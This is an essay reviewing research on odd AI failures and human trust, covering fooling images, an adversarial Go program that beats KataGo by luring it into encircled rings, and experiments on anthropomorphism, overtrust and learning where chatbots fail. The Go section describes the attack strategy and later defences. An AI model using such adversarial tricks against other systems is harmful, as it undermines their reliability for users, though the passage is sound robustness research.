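Adversarial images seem clearer evidence that machines work differently from people. Some are photographs with changes too small to see, like the panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon. Others, called fooling images, are patterns that look meaningless to people, but a classifier confidently labels them as familiar objects.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether these patterns are meaningless to people. They told participants that a machine had labelled each pattern, and asked which of two labels it had chosen. For a golden blob, the choice might be between "bagel" and "pinwheel". Participants picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. Most participants also did better than chance in the other seven experiments, which included patterns resembling television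 static and objects with misleading textures.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that a classifier's odd answers come partly from having to pick a label from a fixed list, on which "bagel" may be the best one available. A person, by contrast, can think that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is a dog. They doubt that this explains the picture of a panda that was classified as a gibbon, since people probably couldn't see a gibbon in it whatever labels they were given. They attribute that difference between people and the machine largely to the limits of human eyes and computer screens.

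Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was much weaker than Zhou and Firestone's figures suggested. In one experiment with 48 images and 48 possible labels, Zhou and Firestone had reported that 88 percent of people agreed with the machine more often than chance. But a participant needed only two matches to be counted in that group, and half of those with a single match were counted as well. By this standard, about 45 percent of people guessing at random would have been counted. The average participant matched the machine on about 10 percent of the images, compared with 2 percent expected by chance.

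Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternatives harder to rule out. For a pattern with a glowing orange curve, which the machine had labelled a volcano, people could also choose a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Agreement with the machine fell to 28.5 percent, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, though the classifier was over 99 percent confident in its labels. People can evidently see some of the features the machine responds to, such as colour and curvature, but don't choose the same label from them. Zhou and Firestone were right that an absurd label may have an understandable cause, but their results give little reason to think that people could predict such labels in ordinary use.

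### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a better test of what an odd failure reveals, because a player's general level is easy to measure. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play against a fixed copy. The second program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

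The attacker plays Go so badly that it loses even to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games.

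One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker won none of 50 games against an updated version, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the same version, even when KataGo used more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried a defence of their own, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

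| Defence | Type of attack | Positions searched by KataGo per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring practice, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring practice, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring practice, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |

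Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, the vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. The defences made attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched more positions. But people find the new rings about as easy to deal with as the old one, while KataGo seems to have to learn to handle each variation separately.

Anyone who judged KataGo's general strength from these games would wrongly rank it below an amateur. The losses can't easily be blamed on the form of the test, since the attacker played by the rules and KataGo had plenty of time. KataGo seems to lack some knowledge that amateurs have. An odd failure can therefore reveal a real gap in a system's competence and still be a very poor guide to its general strength.

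Such a failure can also reveal something about how the system works. The same trick beats several other strong Go programs. In the online discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer attributes this to a shared mistake in how the programs judge whether a group of stones can survive. Another participant objected that nobody had examined the inside of the networks to check. Wang and colleagues had found that ring positions changed KataGo's internal activity mainly in a few places, which supports the developer's explanation but doesn't prove it.

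### Evidence about level and evidence about kind

Odd failures can be a very poor guide to ability elsewhere. Leading AI systems had already reached the gold-medal standard on Olympiad mathematics questions, as Bengio and colleagues describe, when the car wash question spread in February 2026. Anyone who concluded from the car wash answers that language models couldn't reason would have badly underestimated the best models' mathematical ability.

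Defenders of demonstrations can accept this and still argue that odd failures are useful, because such a failure is weak evidence of how capable a system is but good evidence of how its abilities are organised. If those abilities are organised differently from a person's, experience with people is a poor guide to where the system will fail.

A made-up example shows how one failure can be much more informative about kind than about level. Suppose that a viewer considers four types of system equally likely, and that each has the following chance of failing a particular easy question:

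| | Able | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Organised like a person | 1% | 4% |
| Organised differently | 20% | 25% |

The system then fails. The four chances add up to 50, and the two for differently organised systems make up 45 of that, so the probability that the system is organised differently rises from 50 to 90 percent. The two for able systems make up 21, so the probability that it is able falls only from 50 to 42 percent. A viewer who assumed from the start that the system was organised like a person would consider only the top row and put the probability that it is able at 1/5, or 20 percent. Dreyfuss and Raux call this error human projection.

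The example works only if able and weak systems fail at similar rates when their abilities are organised differently. That is plausible for a single question, as the odd ranking in Opper's test suggests, but less so for a large collection of questions. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the models that avoided the most traps were also the most capable in general. Results on many odd questions can therefore reveal something about a model's general ability, even if the result on one viral question doesn't.

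### Predicting a language model as a character

One objection is that experience with people may be quite a good guide to language models, because these models learn from human writing, whereas KataGo learned by playing against itself. A model trained to continue human text has to produce what a particular sort of person would write next. On this account, users can often predict a chatbot by thinking of it as a human-like character, such as a helpful and well-read assistant.

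Li and colleagues' paired questions provide a rough test. Suppose someone predicts that a model will always choose what most of the human raters preferred. If the two versions of each question are weighted equally, this prediction would be right 71 percent of the time for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the ten models, 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 93 percent for an individual human rater. On everyday questions like these, expecting the choices of a sensible person works about as well for a good model as for a human.

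Predicting that the model will choose sensibly works much less well for questions where something has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 made the sensible choice on only 47 percent of those, so this prediction was slightly less accurate than a coin toss. This fits the finding in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* that people predict an AI's choices much less accurately than they predict other people's.

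People who think of the model as a character can also predict the style of its mistakes better than where it will make them. In Opper's test, models that recommended walking explained that the distance was short and that walking would save fuel and be better for the environment. A helpful friend might give the same advice about a trip to the shops. Someone imagining that friend could have predicted the tone and even the reasons, but would have expected the friend to remember the car. A demonstration can warn users about such omissions, even if it teaches them very little about how capable the model is.

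## Does human-likeness cause the overtrust?

Demonstrations of odd failures are meant to reduce overtrust by making a chatbot seem less like a person. That will work only if seeming like a person caused the overtrust. Nearly everyone believes a pocket calculator's answers, though few people think of it as human. If people trust chatbots for similar reasons, because chatbots write well and have usually been right, then someone could come to see a chatbot as a machine and still trust it as much as before.

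### What would show a cause

People who see a machine as more human-like often trust it more, but that correlation doesn't show that seeing it as human-like causes the trust. A year of good answers from a chatbot may lead someone both to trust it and to talk about it like a colleague. Some people also give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about.

An experiment can separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to versions of a system that give the same answers and differ only in how human-like they seem. The researchers need to check that people saw the version meant to be more human-like that way, because otherwise a null result means little. They should record what people do as well as what they say. Some of the answers have to be wrong, since relying more on a system that is always right isn't overtrust.

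### Voices, pronouns and names

The simplest experiments change one cue at a time. Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions to a simulated chatbot, on subjects such as medication, careers and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, except that the opening words described what either "I" or "the system" had found. Some people also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

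The voice made the chatbot seem more human-like, and people who heard it rated the answers as more accurate. The word "I" had neither effect overall. When the chatbot used it, people rated answers about medication as more accurate and answers about careers as less accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that "I" makes detailed medical information sound expert and career advice sound like opinion.

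The voice had no clear effect on how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, or on whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. Yet people who saw the system as more human-like rated it as more trustworthy. The lack of a clear effect doesn't rule out a causal link, because the voice only slightly changed how human-like the system seemed. Judging by the test statistics in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, it raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.17 of a standard deviation, and human-likeness and trustworthiness had a correlation of roughly 0.45. If the whole correlation were causal, the voice would have raised trustworthiness by only 0.17 × 0.45, or about 0.08 of a standard deviation. Even an experiment with 2,165 people would probably miss an effect that small.

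In a follow-up paper, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used the same cues to compare 1,530 people from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, found the chatbot less human-like, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. We would expect this if anthropomorphism drives trust, but generations differ in many other ways, including how often they have caught a chatbot making a mistake. The youngest group was more likely to check answers about cooking, while the oldest was more likely to check answers about health and medication, so lower trust didn't make the youngest more careful on every topic. The voice made a similar difference in every generation.

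An AI agent's communication style seems to affect how human-like people find it more than its name or photo does. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs that varied an agent's name, photo and communication style. The designs explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in how human-like people found the agent, and communication style accounted for most of that. An agent with a human name and photo that wrote like a machine seemed less human than one that wrote like a person. Removing the name and photo might therefore do very little to make an agent seem less human.

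### Making the whole chatbot more human-like

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger test because it changes many cues together. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a human name, wrote informally, varied the speed of its replies, and was warm and curious about the user. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

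Participants then played a trust game for real rewards, choosing how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. In games of this kind, the partner can return a generous share or keep the points. The most human-like version scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but the amounts people entrusted to the two versions differed by only 0.002 of a standard deviation.

This null result is more informative than the one for the voice. Human-likeness rose by about 0.32 of a standard deviation, so if a correlation of 0.45 were wholly causal here too, trust should have risen by about 0.14. The experiment's margin of error was about ±0.11, so it could still have missed a weaker effect.

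Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people didn't find the friendlier chatbot any more competent or intelligent. People did engage with it more, sending it more messages. However, entrusting points to a chatbot mostly tests whether people expect it to treat them fairly, not whether they believe what it says about a drug or a court case. The average may also hide opposite reactions across countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the more human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the human-like versions. With about 100 people per version in each country, those differences are only suggestive.

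At an earlier stage, the researchers asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32 percent mentioned how the conversation flowed, and 24 percent how well it understood their point of view. Fewer than 0.5 percent brought up consciousness, although 75 percent had rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when asked directly. Someone who finds a chatbot human-like because the conversation flows well may not hold any belief about its mind that would be contradicted by seeing it miscount the letters in a word.

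### Changing what people have heard about AI

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, changed what people believed about the chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. They assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

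Participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The companion group also gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The machine video didn't lower ratings below those of people who had seen no video. Emotional ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, but cognitive ratings had room to fall, so explaining how the models work seems to have done little to make people see less of a mind in them.

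Trust in language models' output followed a different pattern. It was highest after the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and lower after the companion video (4.31). Hearing what the systems are useful for raised trust more than hearing that they have intentions did.

The follow-up experiment comes closest to the ideal test. In August 2025, 604 new participants each answered eight difficult questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, most of them after watching one of the videos. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there is completely banned. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it made almost no difference to how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

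| Video | Answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These figures have margins of error of about five percentage points, so a small effect is possible. Contradictions had a much larger effect. People agreed with Theta 85 percent of the time when its answer was consistent and 62 percent when it wasn't. Among those who had watched the machine video, the gap was wider, at 87 and 57 percent. The video therefore changed which answers people followed, but not how many. Their extra care didn't help them here, because Chen and colleagues had made contradictory answers correct as often as consistent ones, but outside the laboratory a contradiction is a better reason to doubt an answer.

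The follow-up also provides a little evidence on whether failures make a machine seem less like a person. Some participants rated language models' mental capacities before working with Theta, and others did so afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 5.83 before and 5.41 after. The tool video group showed a similar drop, but there was no clear drop across all the groups combined, and ratings of emotional capacities didn't change. Faulty answers may make people think a chatbot is less clever without making them think it has fewer feelings.

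A lighter intervention is to change how people write about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of an experiment with 815 people in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Some participants read an article saying that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while others read a version that referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on questions such as whether AI will replace doctors or who is responsible when it does harm. Some views did shift among people who instead read about AI's dangers, so a single reading session can change opinions.

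This experiment provides limited evidence about trust because Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether readers would rely on an AI's answers. When they asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot, readers of the anthropomorphic articles don't seem to have used more human terms than the others, so the articles' wording may not have changed how they thought about AI.

### Warmth and competence

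Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied which qualities make a chatbot seem human and which make people trust it. Their 115 participants, most of them young, had over 2,000 exchanges with chatbots running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For some participants, the researchers instructed the chatbots to show more or less warmth and competence. For the others, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

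| Quality raised from lowest to highest level | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear change |

Competence raised trust far more than anything else did, without making the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human but didn't raise trust. People can evidently trust a chatbot for reasons unrelated to how human it seems.

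But trusting a more capable chatbot isn't overtrust. Warmth isn't evidence that an answer is true, so the 0.60 points of trust it added are more likely to be overtrust than the 2.31 points added by competence. The comparison also depends on how bad the least competent chatbot was, since a very poor one would make competence look especially important. And because the instructions changed how the chatbots wrote, some of the difference in competence may have been only in how competent they sounded.

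### Intelligence, feelings and taking advice

Those were ratings of trust, and people don't always act as their ratings suggest. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measured both in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their answers. Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT is and how capable it is of 20 mental states. The states fell into two groups, intelligence (such as planning and knowing) and experience (such as hope and fear).

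People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to follow its advice when it disagreed with them, while those who attributed more subjective experience to it were slightly less likely to do so. There was strong evidence that people who thought ChatGPT was conscious did not take more of its advice. They did say they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, so a questionnaire alone would have made attributions of consciousness look like a cause for concern.

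Colombatto and colleagues had secretly taken the advice from earlier participants, so it was right about 62 percent of the time, no more often than the people receiving it were. Participants followed 58 percent of the advice that contradicted them and did not become more accurate. They followed it about as often in the second half of the task as in the first, but they had no way to tell which advice had been wrong.

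This study only measured beliefs and didn't try to change them, so trust in the advice could have led people to think of ChatGPT as intelligent. Attributing intelligence to a chatbot also may not count as anthropomorphism. Reasoning and knowing are human traits, but someone who says ChatGPT knows the population of Colombia may mean only that it usually gets such facts right. In that case, the study shows that people take advice they expect to be correct, which has little to do with human-likeness. Attributing feelings is more clearly anthropomorphic, and people who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT didn't take more of its advice.

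This is partly encouraging for demonstrations. When a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, the mistake casts doubt on its intelligence much more than on its feelings, and doubts about its intelligence seem more likely to change what people do. But an ordinary mistake would also cast doubt on its intelligence.

### Morgan and the black box

Most of these experiments measured how much people trust or rely on a system overall. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether human-likeness affects which tasks people give an AI. They expected a more human-like AI to encourage human projection.

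Participants made 60 decisions about school maths problems, half of them easy for people and half hard. Each time, they gave the problem to either a random person or an AI, saw whether it was solved, and earned a few cents if it was. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each type, with more money at stake.

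The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2, and giving everything to people 10.1. Using the AI for both types was therefore over-adoption, though it lowered the expected score by only 1.2 correct answers.

The two groups read different descriptions of the AI before they began. One group read about Morgan, which had a human-like logo, typed out sample answers as if in conversation, and was the subject of active verbs. The other group read about a "black box", in instructions that avoided any reference to a human being. In the final choice, 34 percent of the Morgan group gave the AI everything, compared with 15 percent of the black box group. In the Morgan group, 55 percent made the best choice, compared with 73 percent in the black box group.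 About one person in nine in each group chose something else, so the black box description reduced over-adoption without driving people to reject the AI.

Human projection explains why someone might over-adopt even after seeing dozens of results. Morgan does much better than people on hard problems, so a participant who projects will expect it to beat them on easy problems too. Morgan fails a third of the easy ones, but the participant takes those failures as a sign of slightly lower overall ability, when they show that it is worse than people at that type of problem. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who projects completely ends up giving the AI either all of the work or none of it. The participants' estimates support this account. With Morgan, people who expected more success on easy problems also tended to expect more on hard ones, whereas with the black box the two expectations were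 unrelated by the end.

People read the description before seeing any failures, and it seems to have shaped what they learned from them. This suggests describing the chatbot in less human terms before demonstrating its failures. Otherwise viewers may adjust their general opinion of the chatbot without learning where it fails. But the experiment doesn't establish that the order matters, because nobody read the black box description after seeing failures.

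The evidence is also thin. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, and about 20 people over-adopted in one group compared with 9 in the other. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 35 percentage points, and for best choices it could be close to zero. An earlier experiment, with groups of 150 and 159, had found less over-adoption with the black box but no increase in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they repeated the experiment with the problems labelled as grade school or high school level. That explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The fall in over-adoption appeared both times, so it is better supported than the rise in best choices.

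The effect may also be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers picked success rates that made over-adoption likely. People expected less of the black box from the start, although the gap in over-adoption remained about 20 percentage points after the researchers allowed for this. Calling something a black box also warns people that its workings are unknown, so another name without human associations, such as "the program", might not have worked as well.

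### How much of the overtrust is anthropomorphic

These experiments give little reason to think people rely on chatbots mainly because they see them as persons. The companion video and the friendlier chatbot both made AI seem more human, but neither measurably increased reliance or the points people entrusted. People can also rely too much on machines that nobody would mistake for a person, as the engineering students in Berlin did.

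Signs of competence probably explain more of the overtrust than human-likeness does. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes a chatbot's human-like conversation from its use of citations, orderly answers and a confident tone to imitate experts. An encyclopedia has those expert features too, and readers trust it without thinking of it as a person. A run of good answers can add to the overtrust, especially if the next question is of a kind the chatbot handles badly.

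Human-likeness does seem to contribute to overtrust. A voice made identical answers seem more accurate, warmth raised trust, and a conversational style made false health claims more credible in Liao and Sundar's experiment. These experiments mostly measured what people said they believed. We know less about what people would do, especially when they want advice about a relationship or a personal crisis, where a chatbot's apparent feelings may matter more than in a quiz about populations. None of these experiments tested whether people mistakenly treat a chatbot's account of itself as testimony, as reporters did with Grok's apology.

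Anthropomorphism is hard to separate from signs of competence, because people learned what competence looks like from other people. A person who writes fluently about contract law has usually studied it, and a person who can solve olympiad problems can count letters. Someone who expects the same of a chatbot will be overconfident in it, even if they are sure it has no feelings. The delegation experiment suggests that this kind of anthropomorphism, an assumption about which abilities go together, affects what people do. A demonstration is therefore more likely to help if it shows that skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at another than if it only reminds people that the chatbot isn't human.

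## Do people learn where a system fails, or only trust it less?

Suppose an AI system is right 98 percent of the time on one task, such as translating letters, and 50 percent of the time on another, such as finding legal citations. A user expects it to be right 90 percent of the time on both. That is 8 points too low for translations and 40 points too high for citations, so the average gap between trust and reliability is 24 points. After seeing the system invent a citation, the user lowers both expectations to 70 percent. Overtrust in the citations falls by 20 points, to 20, but undertrust in the translations rises by 20 points, to 28, so the average gap is still 24. If the user had instead expected 95 percent on translations and 60 percent on citations, the average gap would have fallen to 6.5 points.

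Any single expectation between 50 and 98 percent gives the same average gap, because moving it closer to one figure moves it the same distance away from the other. On this measure, a user who trusts the system equally for everything can't become better calibrated within that range just by trusting it less.

A general loss of trust can still help when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses 4, so acting is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80 percent likely to be right. If the two tasks are equally common, the user who expects 90 percent accuracy on both acts on every answer and loses an average of 0.3 points per answer. The user who expects 70 percent on both never acts, so they neither gain nor lose points. The user who expects 95 percent on translations and 60 percent on the other task acts only on the translations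 and gains an average of 0.45 points per answer.

Gans reaches a similar result by modelling a system as a bridge with uneven spans. A walker who can see the pylons crosses only the short spans. Likewise, a system that is too unreliable to use for everything can still be valuable to someone who knows where it works. Gans also derives a limit on how fast users can learn where a system works from experience. They learn slowly when tasks differ in many ways, or when reliability changes abruptly from one task to the next, and both seem true of chatbots.

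### Bidding to use a diagram tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to easy and hard errors with money at stake. Their 577 American participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind used in project planning, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or some other complication. For each one, they saw a sketch of the target and a prompt written by an imaginary user, and earned 10 cents if they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. The researchers had fixed the results in advance so that the tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

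Participants then saw a summary of the tool's record and bid to use it on each of eight new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves. They earned 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Because people paid the random price instead of their own bid, they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought using the tool was worth.

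More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell as they should have, but by much less. That may have been reasonable, since people already had opinions about AI and couldn't be sure that their own prompts would work as well.

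Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had also predicted that the difference would grow with the number of errors, but it didn't. They got mixed results when they tested whether putting the errors on easy diagrams was at least as damaging as adding two more errors.

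Easy errors did have more effect on people's stated views. Participants rated statements, such as one about AI increasing their productivity, before and after the experiment, and these ratings fell further among those who had seen easy errors. The evidence is fairly weak, because the reported *p*-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would have given about 0.07.

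Easy errors may also have put off people who know little about AI. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. They also bid about 9 cents less than better-informed people who had seen the same five easy errors. But the researchers looked for this only afterwards, among dozens of comparisons. The margins of error they report for these small groups are about as narrow as those for the whole sample, which suggests the analysis may have counted each person's eight bids as independent evidence.

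None of this shows whether people learned where the tool failed, because Anthis and colleagues report average bids without separating simple new diagrams from complex ones. Suppose someone saw the tool fail on all five simple diagrams and succeed on all five complex ones, and learned the pattern perfectly. They would bid almost nothing on simple diagrams and nearly 50 cents on complex ones, or about 25 cents on average. Someone who saw the reverse and learned it equally well would have the same average, and so would someone who learned only that the tool works half the time. We would therefore expect similar averages whether or not people learned the pattern.

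### Unexpected errors and unpredictable ones

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two ways uneven ability can cause problems. The system's strengths and weaknesses may differ from what the user expected (poor alignment), or the user may be unsure what they are (poor clarity). Their example is a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else. This unevenness doesn't bother people because they know what a calculator can do.

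People learn where a system fails more easily when their expectations of it are roughly right, because they need fewer examples to confirm them. But they can also learn where a strange system fails if they have enough experience with it or if the pattern is obvious. In the diagram experiment, the pattern was obvious because participants saw the ten tasks in order of difficulty, from simplest to most complex or the reverse, and all the errors came together at one end. Failing on simple diagrams is odd, but it is no harder to describe than failing on complex ones.

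If this explanation is right, people object to being unable to predict when a non-humanlike failure will come, rather than to the failure itself. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by tying errors to something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by scattering the errors at random. They expect people to rely less on a tool with such hidden patterns than on one with an odd but obvious pattern.

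Most clips of chatbots making mistakes do little to show viewers where the system fails. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" learns that its abilities are not what they expected, but can't tell from one example whether the problem is counting, spelling, long words or short questions.

### Why easy errors sometimes cost more trust

Errors on easy tasks had reduced trust more in earlier experiments, such as Madhavan's on target searches and the one in which a parenting chatbot gave unreasonable answers. Anthis and colleagues also based their prediction on *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), in which people judged 30 labels. Each label identified a sentence as coming from a description of either a laptop or a jacket. Ten sentences were easy, such as one asking for "lots of pockets and a hood", ten were difficult, and ten were practically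 impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Eight labels were always wrong, which made the accuracy 73 percent, but the researchers varied which sentences were mislabeled. On average, participants estimated the accuracy at 66 percent when the errors were on easy sentences, 73 percent when they were on difficult ones, and 78 percent when they were on impossible ones.

It looks as though people punish easy errors more heavily. But participants also said whether they agreed with each label, and comparing those answers with their estimates suggests something simpler:

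| Sentences with the eight wrong labels | Labels participants rejected | Labels they estimated were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36% | 34% |
| Difficult | 21% | 27% |
| Impossible | 14% | 22% |

People who saw easy errors estimated about as many errors as they had spotted. People who saw errors on impossible sentences spotted far fewer, because nobody told them the right answers and many accepted the label when in doubt, but they seem to have guessed that they had missed some. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily, but these figures can be explained without assuming that people penalise obvious errors more. The participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had written the labels, so their judgements are weak evidence of how people see AI.

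People in Madhavan's experiment could see the easy misses for themselves, so noticing may explain part of that result too. In the diagram experiment, everyone could see whether each diagram was right, and the summary afterwards gave the error rate, so easy errors could not have seemed more frequent than hard ones.

Noticing doesn't explain the parenting experiment, in which the answers in both groups were equally and visibly useless. The design of the diagram experiment offers another explanation, which is compatible with human projection. Participants who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on all the hard ones. In the earlier example of human projection, one easy failure lowered a user's belief that a system was able from 80 percent to 33, and one hard failure lowered it only to 64. But if the same user sees both an easy task and a hard one, and the system fails just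 one of them, the same expected failure rates give almost the same result either way:

- Easy failure, hard success: (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.75
- Hard failure, easy success: (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

A success on a hard question makes up for a failure on an easy one. In the simplest logistic model that examiners use, it does so exactly, because a test-taker's estimated ability depends only on how many questions they got right. People who judged the diagram tool as they would judge a student therefore had little reason to bid less after seeing errors on easy questions. The parenting experiment varied how odd the failures were without adding harder successes to offset them. Most failure demonstrations also leave out harder successes, since someone who shares a clip of a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word rarely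 includes a clip of it proving a theorem.

The tasks may also matter. Almost anyone could copy a diagram with three boxes, or one with seven given a little more time, so failing at either may have seemed equally odd. Recommending baby food to someone asking about car seats is a stranger mistake for a chatbot than putting an arrow in the wrong place.

The difference between bids and trust ratings is a less convincing explanation. People may say they are disappointed in AI but still pay for a tool whose record they have just seen. However, the parenting experiment also measured a choice, and fewer people chose the chatbot after unreasonable failures.

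We also can't rule out chance. The researchers planned for a sample that would reliably detect a difference of about 5 cents. The difference they found is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 1 cent in the unexpected direction to 3 cents in the expected one. Two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so easy errors could lower bids by the same amount and the experiment might well have missed it.

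### What people infer from a single answer

A demonstration teaches people where a system fails only if they draw the right conclusions from it about other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these conclusions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

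People did not revise their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. To find pairs that did change people's minds, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the judgements collected so far and used it to choose more pairs. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46 percent chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. The predicted chance was low when the questions were unrelated, as when a right answer about a television comedy was followed by a basic arithmetic question.

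BERT's predictions also fit human projection. It predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colours would be unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to. These are predictions rather than direct observations of people, but they were reasonably accurate. When shown one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a rule based only on whether the observed answer was right. The test pairs came mostly from the extremes of BERT's predictions, which probably made them easier to tell apart.

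Vafa and colleagues point out that this way of generalising can make a more capable model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will reasonably assume that it can solve single-variable problems too. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong. The user of the first model gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

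Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' actual answers. For a user willing to act on a 50 percent chance of being right, correctly expecting a right answer and correctly expecting a wrong one counted equally. For a user who needed 99 percent, correctly expecting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as correctly expecting a right one. GPT-4 had the best score at the lower threshold and the worst at the higher one. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

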